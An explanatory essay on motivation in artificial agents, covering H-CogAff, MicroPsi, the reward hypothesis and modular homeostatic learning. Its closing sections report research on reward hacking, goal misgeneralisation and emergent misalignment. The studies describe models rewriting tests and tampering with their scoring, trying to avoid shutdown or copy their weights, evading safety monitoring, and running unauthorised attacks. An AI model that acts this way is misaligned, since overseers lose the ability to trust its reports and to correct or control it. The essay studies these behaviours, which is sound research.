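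H-CogAff has three layers that run at the same time. The reactive layer responds directly to events, and the deliberative layer considers possible actions and makes plans. A self-monitoring layer, which Sloman calls meta-management, watches the other processes and redirects them. *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Sloman, 2008) adds an always-on alarm mechanism that normally does nothing. When it detects an emergency, it can take over many other processes at once and make the agent freeze or flee. It has to be fast, so it relies on crude pattern matching and sometimes gives false alarms. One job of the self-monitoring layer is to decide when an alarm may interrupt.

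On this view, several emotions are patterns of interruption. Sloman also points out that states like grief and jealousy can lie dormant for long periods and then easily reawaken. A grieving man may work normally all morning, then be unable to concentrate when a colleague mentions his wife. In MicroPsi, an emotion describes the system's current settings, so a dormant emotion would have to be stored elsewhere, perhaps in memories that can change those settings later. In both approaches, emotions need no mechanism of their own. Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz write in *The architectural basis of affective states and processes* that the more human-like robot emotions emerge from many mechanisms that serve other purposes.

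H-CogAff is mostly a proposal. Sloman calls his diagram of it "sketchy", and he and his co-authors describe the architecture as conjectured. But his group built SimAgent, a toolkit for trying out combinations of reactive, deliberative and self-monitoring parts. H-CogAff is also supposed to extend its own architecture as it develops. SimAgent could in principle support this, but in 2008 Sloman knew of only one researcher who had experimented with the possibility.

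Catriona Kennedy built a program to protect a computer from intruders. Several monitors watch the main system and one another. After training, each can detect a fault in any part, including itself, and repair it by restoring the original code. An intruder therefore has to disable all the monitors at once. The program defends itself effectively without any need that runs low or any signal like pain.

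### Desires without rewards

Sloman directly challenges reward-based theories with the idea of architecture-based motivation, in which a mechanism produces motives without any expected reward. He suggests that a mechanism similar to a reflex could turn a stimulus into a desire instead of a movement.

He illustrates this with a very simple machine that copies perceived events into desires. Suppose it sees a block fall off a table. Its perceptual system stores a description of the event, and another mechanism copies that description into a list of things to bring about. The machine then looks for a way to make a block fall off a table. If its first push fails, it tries pushing from the other side. Once the block falls, it deletes the item from the list. The machine has pursued a goal and adapted its behaviour to reach it without predicting or receiving a reward.

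The reward view becomes empty if "reward" just means whatever an agent is trying to achieve, because it would then claim only that every motive has a goal. A defender of the view would be relying on this definition if they replied that the machine's reward was getting what it wanted.

A reward function can exist only in an observer's description of a machine. For example, someone could write down a function that a machine appears to maximise, with one point for each item it completes on its list. The machine does not calculate these points, and it would behave the same if nobody had thought of them. By contrast, if a programmer deleted the pleasure signal from MicroPsi, the agents would stop learning which foods satisfy their hunger.

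The item on the machine's list guides its planning and keeps it trying after a failure. Those are good reasons to call the item a goal, even if one could deny that the machine has desires. A programmer's label alone certainly does not make the item a desire. Whether the machine feels any longing is a separate question, and the reward view does not depend on the answer either.

The machine is a counterexample to the claim that all motives must serve a reward, but it doesn't show how many human or animal motives work without one. Any theory also has to explain why dopamine neurons respond much as reinforcement learning would predict. The machine can learn what its actions do by comparing what it expected with what happened, but it can't learn which desires are worth having, so it would copy a house fire as readily as a falling block. To become more selective through experience, it would need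 some way to evaluate the results.

Evolution could do some of the selecting instead. A mechanism that made a young animal want to recreate whatever it had just seen could give it useful practice without a reward function. In Singh and colleagues' box world, the best reward function provided such practice. Selection would keep the mechanism if the practice helped later, even if the animal expected no benefit.

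### Needs for an agent that only talks

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) applies the Psi approach to an agent that has no body and only converses, so hunger and thirst are of little use to it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities.) The agent regulates competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity (the quality of its connection with the user), legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence. Most of these come directly from MicroPsi, so the list is still a human one without the physiological needs.

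Mikeda and Goertzel also draw on CLARION, Ron Sun's architecture, which combines fast motivational signals with slower, explicit goals. They adopt Sun's idea that drives change with the situation and combine with one another, and they add a stricter separation between the agent's general state of mind and its interpretation of a particular event.

The agent should keep each need within a target band and should not push any of them as high as possible. Mikeda and Goertzel want to avoid an agent that tries to "maximize nurturing forever". A heating system that keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees works in the same way, since it does nothing while the temperature is in the band. This would give a conversational agent the satiation that ordinary language-model training lacks. After comforting someone enough, it would have no further reason to continue. (The published equation does not quite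 achieve this. It has a single target for each need instead of a band, and it works only if the quantity it subtracts from the target is the need's current level, although the text calls that quantity a deficit.)

Each turn of the conversation goes through ten stages. The agent takes in what the user has said, estimates its needs, sets its modulators, and summarises its state with a label such as "concern". It then interprets the situation, lists possible actions, scores them and carries one out. Afterwards it compares the outcome with what it expected, learns from the difference, and updates its motivational state. Mikeda and Goertzel call the summary before the action a "feeling" and the evaluation afterwards an "emotion". The actions are general, such as clarifying, empathising or staying silent, and the agent produces wording only after it has chosen one. If a distressed student begins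 a session, the needs for nurturing, affinity and competence all become urgent, and the agent might empathise and then guide the student through a breathing exercise. A research assistant with the same architecture but different weights might respond to a vague request by asking a question, because this reduces its uncertainty with less effort than a long search.

The scoring rule has a flaw that matters for safety. For each goal, the agent combines the considerations in favour of an action and multiplies the result by one minus each objection. Mikeda and Goertzel say this gives strong objections, especially about legitimacy or safety, something like a veto. But the agent then adds up the results for all the goals, so an objection cancels only the contribution of its own goal, whereas a real veto would have to apply to the whole sum. Suppose competence, nurturing and legitimacy have equal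 weight. An action that scores 0.9 on the first two and 0 on legitimacy, because of a total objection, gets 1.8. A harmless action that scores 0.5 on all three gets 1.5, so the agent chooses the illegitimate one.

MetaMo, a framework Goertzel helped develop, sits above the needs and has two "overgoals": individuation, which favours continuity and caution, and transcendence, which favours exploration and change. They derive from Goertzel's broader claim, in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), that any open-endedly intelligent system must balance a drive to survive and keep its identity against a drive to grow beyond its present form. A MetaMo agent's behaviour could not confirm this claim, because its designers give it both tendencies from the start.

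MetaMo also requires the agent's motives to be stable. If x and y are two possible motivational states, F is one cycle of interpreting and deciding, and d measures the distance between states, then

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, with c less than 1

If c is 0.8 and ε is 0.02, two states that start 1 unit apart will be at most 0.82 apart after one cycle and 0.676 after two, and the maximum gap keeps shrinking towards 0.1. A small disturbance therefore can't grow into a large change of motive over a few cycles. This makes the agent steadier but doesn't improve its motives, since an agent whose motives all settled into a harmful state would also meet the condition. Mikeda and Goertzel have not yet shown mathematically how their scoring rule fits with this guarantee.

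Code for MetaMo is publicly available, according to the project page *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*. The conversational agent is at an earlier stage. Mikeda and Goertzel call their paper an architectural synthesis rather than a description of a complete implemented system. They report no experiments, and the distressed student is a hypothetical example, so there is no evidence yet that a conversational agent with such needs would behave better than an ordinary language model, or even differently.

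They hope that explicit needs would let people trace an agent's behaviour to a recorded motive, whereas most present systems leave motivation implicit in prompts or training. But they worry that a system could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing a hidden objective, so they want its states and actions to remain open to inspection. The risk is greater because their design uses a language model to help suggest possible actions. That model would bring dispositions from its training that the table of needs would not show.

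## Does a capable agent need many drives or one objective?

MicroPsi gives an agent fourteen needs, while a chess program has one score to maximize. Animals have several drives, but that may only reflect how they evolved. Many reinforcement learning researchers think a single objective is enough for any agent, however capable. Critics reply that one number can't capture everything an agent might care about, and that relying on one is dangerous.

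### The case for one objective

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues (2021) went further and argued that intelligence can arise from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. They imagine an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it would have to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them and persuade people to help.

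Researchers more often give each ability its own objective, such as predicting the next word for language. According to McGill University lecture slides on the paper, that approach has led to great progress in separate areas, but combining the pieces has been very difficult. The pebble collector would develop each ability only as far as it helped with collecting pebbles, so its abilities would fit together from the start. Silver and colleagues also regard a single reward as the general case, because it can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. A method that can maximise any reward can therefore handle those combinations too.

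### Turning preferences into one number

Older support comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It gives four conditions, or axioms, under which a single number for each outcome can represent an agent's preferences between gambles. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains these axioms using an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

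- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate also prefers the apple to the chocolate.
- Independence: an agent that prefers the apple to the banana also prefers a coin toss for the apple or chocolate to a toss of the same coin for the banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the other two, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

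An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, a rule giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. For example, we can assign the apple 1 and the chocolate 0. If the agent is indifferent between the banana and a 60 per cent chance of the apple (with chocolate otherwise), the banana gets 0.6. The agent must then prefer the banana to an even chance of apple or chocolate, which has an average utility of 0.5.

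The theorem does not describe how the agent makes its choices. The agent might calculate utilities, or it might have fourteen competing needs that happen to produce consistent choices. As with the points for Sloman's block-copying machine, the utility function may exist only in an observer's description. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar complaint about an example from Silver and colleagues, arguing that interpreting a squirrel's behaviour as maximising a "survival" reward doesn't explain how that reward works or help anyone build a machine that behaves like a squirrel. The same caution applies to arguments that agents with many different goals would protect themselves, since those arguments often describe the goals as utility functions.

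Real people often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that goals are distinct from behaviour, so a person can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a defender can dismiss any inconsistent choice as a mistake.

### When a reward can express a goal

A utility function can judge a whole history at once, whereas a learning agent needs a reward at each step. One could define the reward as the change in utility that each step brings, but calculating it might require a memory of everything that had happened so far. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. If the same experience t comes before two possible futures, it multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between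 them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ give

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where h is what happens after t. Suppose two futures are worth 10 and 6, t brings a reward of 1, and γ(t) is 0.9. With t in front, the futures are worth 10 and 6.4, so the gap between them has shrunk from 4 to 3.6. An experience can shrink a preference or remove it, but it can't reverse it.

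Ordinary preferences can reverse depending on what happened earlier. A woman may want meat for dinner if she had fish for lunch, and fish if she had meat. A reward that depends only on the present meal can't express this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have this problem and gives efficient algorithms for detecting them. One remedy is to let the agent observe at dinner what it had for lunch, so that the reward can depend on both meals. A similar remedy works for needs that satiate, such as hunger. The value of food depends on earlier meals, but an agent that senses its current food level doesn't have to remember them.

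### Food and water

Suppose an agent has a target of 10 units of food and 10 of water. We could score its holdings by adding them up, where a higher score is better, or by adding the squared distances from each target, where a lower score is better.

| Food | Water | Plain sum | Squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |

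The plain sum ranks the first two rows equally, although an agent with no water would soon die. The squared rule ranks the balanced holdings higher. It also penalises the agent with 20 units of food for having too much, while the plain sum ranks that agent as highly as one that has reached both targets.

Scalarisation means combining several objectives into one number. Vamplew and colleagues point out that using a weighted sum can make some good compromises impossible to choose. Suppose an agent can have food and water in the amounts (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4), and the weights add up to 1. The balanced option always scores 4, and one of the others always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the balanced option win. The squared rule does choose it, because its squared distances from the target of (10, 10) add up to 72, compared with 100 for each of the others.

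The squared rule still gives one number, so this objection applies to linear weighting and doesn't rule out a single objective. To argue for several objectives, one would have to show that some goals can't be represented by a single number, or that keeping the objectives separate has practical advantages.

### Goals that break the axioms

Some goals seem impossible to compare. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of justice and mercy. A judge who can't rank a just sentence against a merciful one is not necessarily indifferent between them. If she were, making the merciful sentence a day shorter should lead her to prefer it, but it may not. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function can't encode goals that are incomparable in this way. Mathematics can still represent them, since the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility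 theory in 1962 that doesn't require every pair of options to be comparable. But the judge must still pass a sentence, and an observer could wrongly infer from her choice that she ranks one option above the other.

Strict priorities violate continuity. A robot taxi that put safety absolutely first would consider fares only to break ties. No fare would make up for even a tiny chance of a crash, so there would be no break-even point and no utility function could represent the taxi's preferences. But this taxi would never drive, since every trip carries some risk. People who say that safety comes first usually mean that it has a very large weight, which one number can express.

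Limits on averages are a better example. Suppose the taxi should earn as much as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy a day on average. Parking all day earns nothing and uses 4 units.

| Plan | Average fares | Average energy | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | yes |
| B | 8 | 12 | no |
| A on half the days, parked on the rest | 2.5 | 7 | yes |
| B on half the days, parked on the rest | 4 | 8 | yes |

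The taxi should choose A over B, but B over A if it must alternate each with parking. This violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for goals with this kind of limit. An energy budget isn't obviously irrational. A designer can replace the limit with a penalty for each unit of energy used, which makes the objective a single number again, but the taxi will then go over budget whenever fares are high enough.

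### Does the brain add everything up?

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have many objectives. Even salt intake involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and sensors of blood osmolality. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Parts of the brain may represent food and drink in a "common currency", but their relative values change with the animal's state, and Vamplew and colleagues think this limits any account based on a single objective.

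However, a formula like Keramati and Gutkin's predicts a changing exchange rate, and their formula yields one number. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, tested such a reward on a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints. The animal needed two nutrients and died if either level strayed too far from its target. Its reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the two targets, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture. It learned to walk, find food and balance its diet from this one number. Its long-term diet followed three different patterns that biologists have observed in real animals, depending on the simulated metabolism. A single learner can therefore produce much of the behaviour that seems to come from several drives, though this doesn't establish that animals' brains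 work that way.

The practical argument for separate objectives is stronger. If an agent learns about food and water separately, it can adapt almost at once when their relative importance changes. An agent that has only received a combined score has to learn again, because it can't tell which part of the score came from food. Separate objectives could also make decisions easier to explain. A self-driving car that tracked travel time, energy use and expected harm separately could report which it had sacrificed, and engineers could adjust the balance.

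Vamplew and colleagues worry most about safety. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to make paperclips. But the danger comes from having an objective that no amount can satisfy, not from having only one objective. An agent that follows the squared rule has a single objective and stops gathering food when it has 10 units. Adding a desire for unlimited pebbles to an agent that already wanted unlimited paperclips would make it no safer.

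### One learner per need

Even if one number can describe what an agent wants, the agent may learn better with separate parts for separate needs. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a simulated grid. Each corner held an unlimited supply of one of four resources. The agent started in the middle and could see only the nine squares around it. Its four internal levels began at 0.5, had set points of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. It had to learn during a single life of 30,000 steps, while its levels dropped.

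The single learner was one neural network whose reward was the drop in a combined drive, calculated with Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The modular agent had four smaller networks that together had about as many adjustable weights as the single network. Each network's reward depended on only one need, but all four received information about the same surroundings and all the internal levels. Before each step, every network estimated the value of moving in each direction, and the agent added up the estimates. If the food network's estimates were 5 for left and 1 for right, and the water network's were 2 and 4, the totals would be 7 and 5, and the agent would go left.

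Learning agents usually begin with a period of random movement to discover what is available. The single learner did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps, but the modular agent did as well as the best single learners or better with almost no random movement. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need makes the agent explore in ways that help it meet the others. When hunger takes the agent to the food, the network responsible for water gets data from parts of the grid where it would never have led the agent.

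The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner, while the single learner overshot its set points at first. Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The single learner's control of the other three levels deteriorated and did not clearly recover, but the modular agent handled the change well.

The follow-up study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), found the same advantages in various simulated environments. The modular agents also still coped as the number of conflicting needs increased. One general reason to expect this is that the burden on a standard learner grows exponentially with the number of variables it must track, as *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains. If each need can be at ten levels, four needs give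 10,000 combinations, while four learners that each consider one need face only 40 cases between them.

These results are more about learning than about goals. Both agents end up with one number for each action, but the modular agent combines the needs after learning about each one, while the single learner's reward combines them beforehand. In the 2022 experiment, the two agents' objectives also differed slightly. The single learner's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the shortfalls, while the four modules' drives added up to the sum of the squared shortfalls. The single learner's reward therefore put more weight on whichever need was furthest from its set point, which may explain part of the difference in performance.

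### Dithering, deadlock and bargaining

An agent can waste time by switching between needs. Suppose food and water are ten steps apart and the agent's levels of both fall by 0.1 per step, so walking from one to the other uses one unit of each. A mouthful restores two units. An agent that always serves its most urgent need may take one mouthful of food, walk to the water, take one mouthful there and walk back. Each round trip restores two units of each and uses two, so its levels never rise overall. If it took three mouthfuls at every stop, it would have a net gain of four units of each per round trip. MicroPsi's focus modulator reduces this switching by making it harder for another need to take over. An agent that plans for the total would avoid the problem anyway, because it would account for the food and water used on the walk.

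Adding up the modules' values can also leave an agent stuck. Suppose three corridors meet at a junction, with food, water and warmth each four steps away at the far ends. Each module assigns a value of 10 × 0.9ᵏ to being k steps from its resource. At the junction, each value is 6.56, for a total of 19.68. A step towards the food raises its module's value to 7.29 but lowers the other two to 5.90 each, for a total of 19.10. The agent therefore stays at the junction while its levels of all three resources fall. If it has to keep moving, it steps into a corridor and comes straight back. It goes all the way to a resource only when one need is weighted more than 1.8 times as heavily as each of the others.

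The agent fails because each module's forecasts are correct only if that module controls all the agent's later steps, which can't be true of every module. A single learner rewarded for the total would learn that visiting the three resources in turn is better than standing still. The problem is less severe on the grid that Dulberg and colleagues used, because a step from the centre takes the agent closer to two corners at once.

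Voting creates a different problem, because it can give the agent circular preferences even when each module's preferences are consistent. Suppose the food module ranks an orchard above a river and the river above a cave. The water module prefers the river, then the cave, then the orchard, and the warmth module prefers the cave, then the orchard, then the river. A majority favours the orchard over the river, the river over the cave, and the cave over the orchard. Someone could keep charging the agent a small fee to move to the place it prefers, and it would never reach a place it wouldn't pay to leave.

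Adding up the modules' values avoids these circles, but the values need a common scale. If one module's values were ten times too large, it would nearly always determine what the agent did. And if modules earned rewards whenever the agent took the actions they rated highest, they would learn to inflate their ratings. Modules might instead trade priority, with hunger counting for less now and more later, but some part of the agent would have to enforce the trade. Dulberg and colleagues suggest an additional learner that adjusts the weight of each need. This learner would need its own measure of how well the agent was doing overall, which is something close to a single objective.

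### Can language models keep two quantities in balance?

A user can ask a language model to look after several quantities without building any drives into it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how well this works with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each test ran ten times for 100 steps, and the model could see its earlier actions. In the simplest homeostatic test, the model chose how much to consume at each step to keep one level near its target while random changes pushed the level up and down. Both models mostly succeeded.

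With two independent levels, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes let one rise far above its target. The task was no harder to understand, and a short program could do it by consuming just enough of each resource to make up any shortfall, and none when the level was too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to target for about 40 steps, then consumed more and more of the second resource until that level was more than 200 units too high. In another, it raised its consumption of the second resource five units at a time to 325 per step, and that level finished 10,978 units above target. For most of that run, it kept the first level within about ten units of its target.

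Another test had no upper targets, but each resource became less valuable as the model collected more of it, so the best policy was to split the harvest. In one run Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing ten units between the two resources, but from the eleventh step it put all ten into the first. It ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Telling the models to balance the two resources helped but did not eliminate the failures.

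Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble the runaway optimisation people fear from a paperclip maximiser. They published the full logs but no overall failure rates, and they chose the examples to illustrate types of failure, so it is hard to say how common each type was. The revised version of February 2026 still covers only these two models, which now lag far behind the best, so the results don't show whether newer models fail in the same way.

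The cause is also uncertain. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may score several qualities as a weighted sum, which can favour putting everything into one of them. They also suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions. The run that went up in fives looks a lot like a model continuing a number sequence, which wouldn't require a desire for more of anything. Researchers could test this by hiding the earlier actions, which the model didn't need for the task. If the runaway consumption stopped, copying would be the likely explanation.

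Pihlakas and Kuriakose plan a stricter test in which the two resources are useful only together, like left and right shoes. Until newer models pass tests like these, a developer who needs to keep two quantities in balance would do better to have ordinary code calculate the shortfalls and limit what the model can consume.

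## What motives does training give a language model?

If a language model has anything like motives, they came from training, whereas Bach wrote a table of needs directly into MicroPsi. Text prediction teaches the model how people with all sorts of motives write and act, and fine-tuning makes it usually respond as one kind of character. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

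### Motives learned from text

To predict the next line of a story in which a miser finds a purse, a model has to learn something about what misers want. It also has to predict what a saint would do with the purse. Training penalises only wrong predictions, so a model can learn to predict greed without becoming greedy. But it still learns detailed patterns of human motivation, which later training or a user's request can bring out.

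In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler points out that the writers and characters in the training text value their continued existence, seek power and plan for the long term, and that a model can reproduce those patterns when the context activates them. He calls this the mimicry channel. Through it, a model can acquire motives that evolved in people, even though the model never had to survive. Drexler thinks that patterns learned this way depend on context and are easier to change than an animal's drives.

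According to one popular account, the persona selection model, a language model learns many characters from text prediction, and fine-tuning then strengthens and refines one of them, the Assistant. Developers try to specify this character in advance. Anthropic, for instance, has written a long document, which it calls a constitution, describing the values and temperament it wants its Claude models to have. Such a document is good evidence of what a developer intends, but only tests of the model can establish what training produced.

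Some of the best evidence that fine-tuning acts on whole characters is a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. When researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, the models also became more likely to express a desire to rule over humanity, although nothing in the code expressed such a desire. One explanation is that the model has learned what sort of writer would produce such code, and that fine-tuning shifts it towards that writer's whole character. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation by linking the effect to patterns of activity inside the network, including one named the "toxic persona" feature.

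### What a reward does to an agent

Suppose an agent can either put a piece of litter in a bin or walk past it, and starts by doing each half the time. A common kind of reinforcement learning changes the log-odds of the action that the agent has just taken by

α × R × (1 − p)

where R is the reward, p is the probability the agent gave to that action, and α sets the size of the step. If α and R are both 1, the first reward for using the bin raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.62, and the second raises it to 0.71. R only scales the change, and the agent need not observe or predict it.

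The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued on these grounds that a trained agent does not aim at reward, a claim that *Two notions of a goal* discusses. Each update strengthens the processing that led to the reward, such as recognising litter and walking towards it. Suppose the agent later discovers that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button. Training has never strengthened button-pressing in this agent. If the agent now pursues tidiness, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the agent to press buttons instead of picking up litter.

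Training that selects agents for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded for going to a bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room, training also favours agents that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected mice for fitness but produced mice that want food.

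*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric used to evaluate an agent during learning from the target states that the agent tries to bring about. A model can still steer towards target states after training ends, when the metric no longer changes it. People keep learning while they act, which may be why the two notions are easy to confuse.

Turner's argument doesn't rule out agents that want reward, and it is weaker for language models. The litter-collecting agent starts with no thoughts about reward, so training has none to strengthen. But a language model learns about graders, exams and reinforcement learning from text before it receives its first reward. If it sometimes works out what the grader rewards and scores well as a result, training will strengthen that habit. Turner accepted in 2025 that this could happen.

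### Coins, keys and coloured spheres

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though its reward in training was correct. The first three experiments below come from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), and the fourth comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022).

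| What earned reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level | The coin could be anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Reaching a yellow line in a maze | The maze held a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
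| Visiting spheres in the right order, alongside a bot that knew it | The bot used a wrong order | Followed the bot and lost points |

The agent in the first experiment still competently dodged enemies and obstacles. In a later repeat, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent might have had this small advantage because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it ran straight past coins.

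Langosco and colleagues then examined the agent's two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each situation will lead to, and the actor learns from those estimates which way to move. The critic gave its highest values to situations beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. In training, nobody could have distinguished getting the coin, which was rewarded, from being near the wall, which the critic rated highest, or moving right, which the actor did.

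Collecting keys was an instrumental goal that the agent came to pursue for its own sake. During training, keys were scarce and there was always another chest to open, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test, half the keys were useless. The agent collected them anyway, and occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn such substitute goals because they are simpler than the intended goal or come up more often, and compare them to the human taste for rich food.

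In the experiment with the spheres, the agent could observe its rewards, and the drop in its score was enough to show that it was visiting the spheres in the wrong order. It kept following the bot anyway as its score fell further below zero. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent trained on reward must want reward.

The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of sums with two unknown letters. In every example, the right first step was to ask for the letters' values. When they then asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked, "What's 6?"

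These failures can get worse as an agent becomes more capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans by using one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to judge those results. If the judging model is biased, improving the predictions only helps the agent reach the wrong goal.

More varied training can help. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the researchers knew which coincidence to break because they had created it. A language model's training contains an enormous number of coincidences, and its developers will not have noticed most of them.

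### When the score becomes the target

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task as intended. A coding model might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. A successful hack produces high scores, so training strengthens it, whereas goal misgeneralisation produces low scores when conditions change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of danger from advanced AI, reviews the evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). It finds that modern AI agents often cheat, sometimes while referring to the instructions that forbid it. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman that MIRI cites, 72 per cent of the episodes with reward hacking included an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning.

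In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to cheat on small things becomes worse in other ways. They fine-tuned models on 1,073 short dialogues in which a user asked for something like a poem or a simple function and explained how they would judge it, and the assistant gave a poor answer that met the stated test. For example, if the user was going to count polite phrases, the assistant might fill an email with them. The researchers filtered out anything harmful or dishonest.

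The resulting models preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write scoring rules for themselves, they wrote ones that gave the highest score. In a chess game played through a computer terminal, one model tried to hack the game 94 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 also began to talk about establishing a dictatorship and, in some tests, tried to avoid being shut down. It generally gave misaligned answers less often than models other researchers had trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but it gave some kinds more often, such as attempts to copy its weights to avoid deletion. This wider change occurred only when the training included a variety of hacks, not when it used the coding tasks alone.

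Training a model to cheat does not always change its other behaviour this much. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reward-hacking models scored 0 per cent on the main test of misalignment. One of them was a version of GPT-4o trained, like the models in the previous experiment, to imitate finished examples. Its "toxic persona" feature had still become more active, and the researchers treated such signs as a possible early warning of misalignment.

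Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran a much larger experiment in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train a large model on 80 real training environments where they knew it could cheat. Afterwards it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated security tests, tampered with its own scoring and tried to get round safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. Yet in tests with no clear grader and no high-scoring way to misbehave, the trained model seemed well behaved. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task it was working on.

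The dialogues that Taylor and colleagues used might have changed the character more broadly because every example showed a bad assistant's finished answer, while reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own behaviour only when it is rewarded. This explanation is a guess, since the experiments also used different models and tasks, and the GPT-4o version that scored 0 per cent had also learned by imitation. Qi and colleagues tentatively call reward hacking in training a plausible risk factor behind recent security incidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored.

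### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model that games its tests may just have learned a few tricks. To find out whether its behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader, researchers have to change that belief and keep everything else the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, tried to do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

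Researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's texts, graders reward a certain style of code and the developer prefers the opposite. The second copy's texts reversed these preferences. The researchers measured how often each copy used the first style. If it appeared in 80 per cent of the first copy's programs and 30 per cent of the second's, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both preferences would have a gap near zero.

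The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on the grader. In one test the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool that it needed for its task, and whether it kept the promise varied with what it believed the grader rewarded.

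To check their method, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The method seems to detect what it should, though it only ranks one authority against another and can't measure the motive's absolute strength. Results from versions without safety training also don't establish how the finished product behaves.

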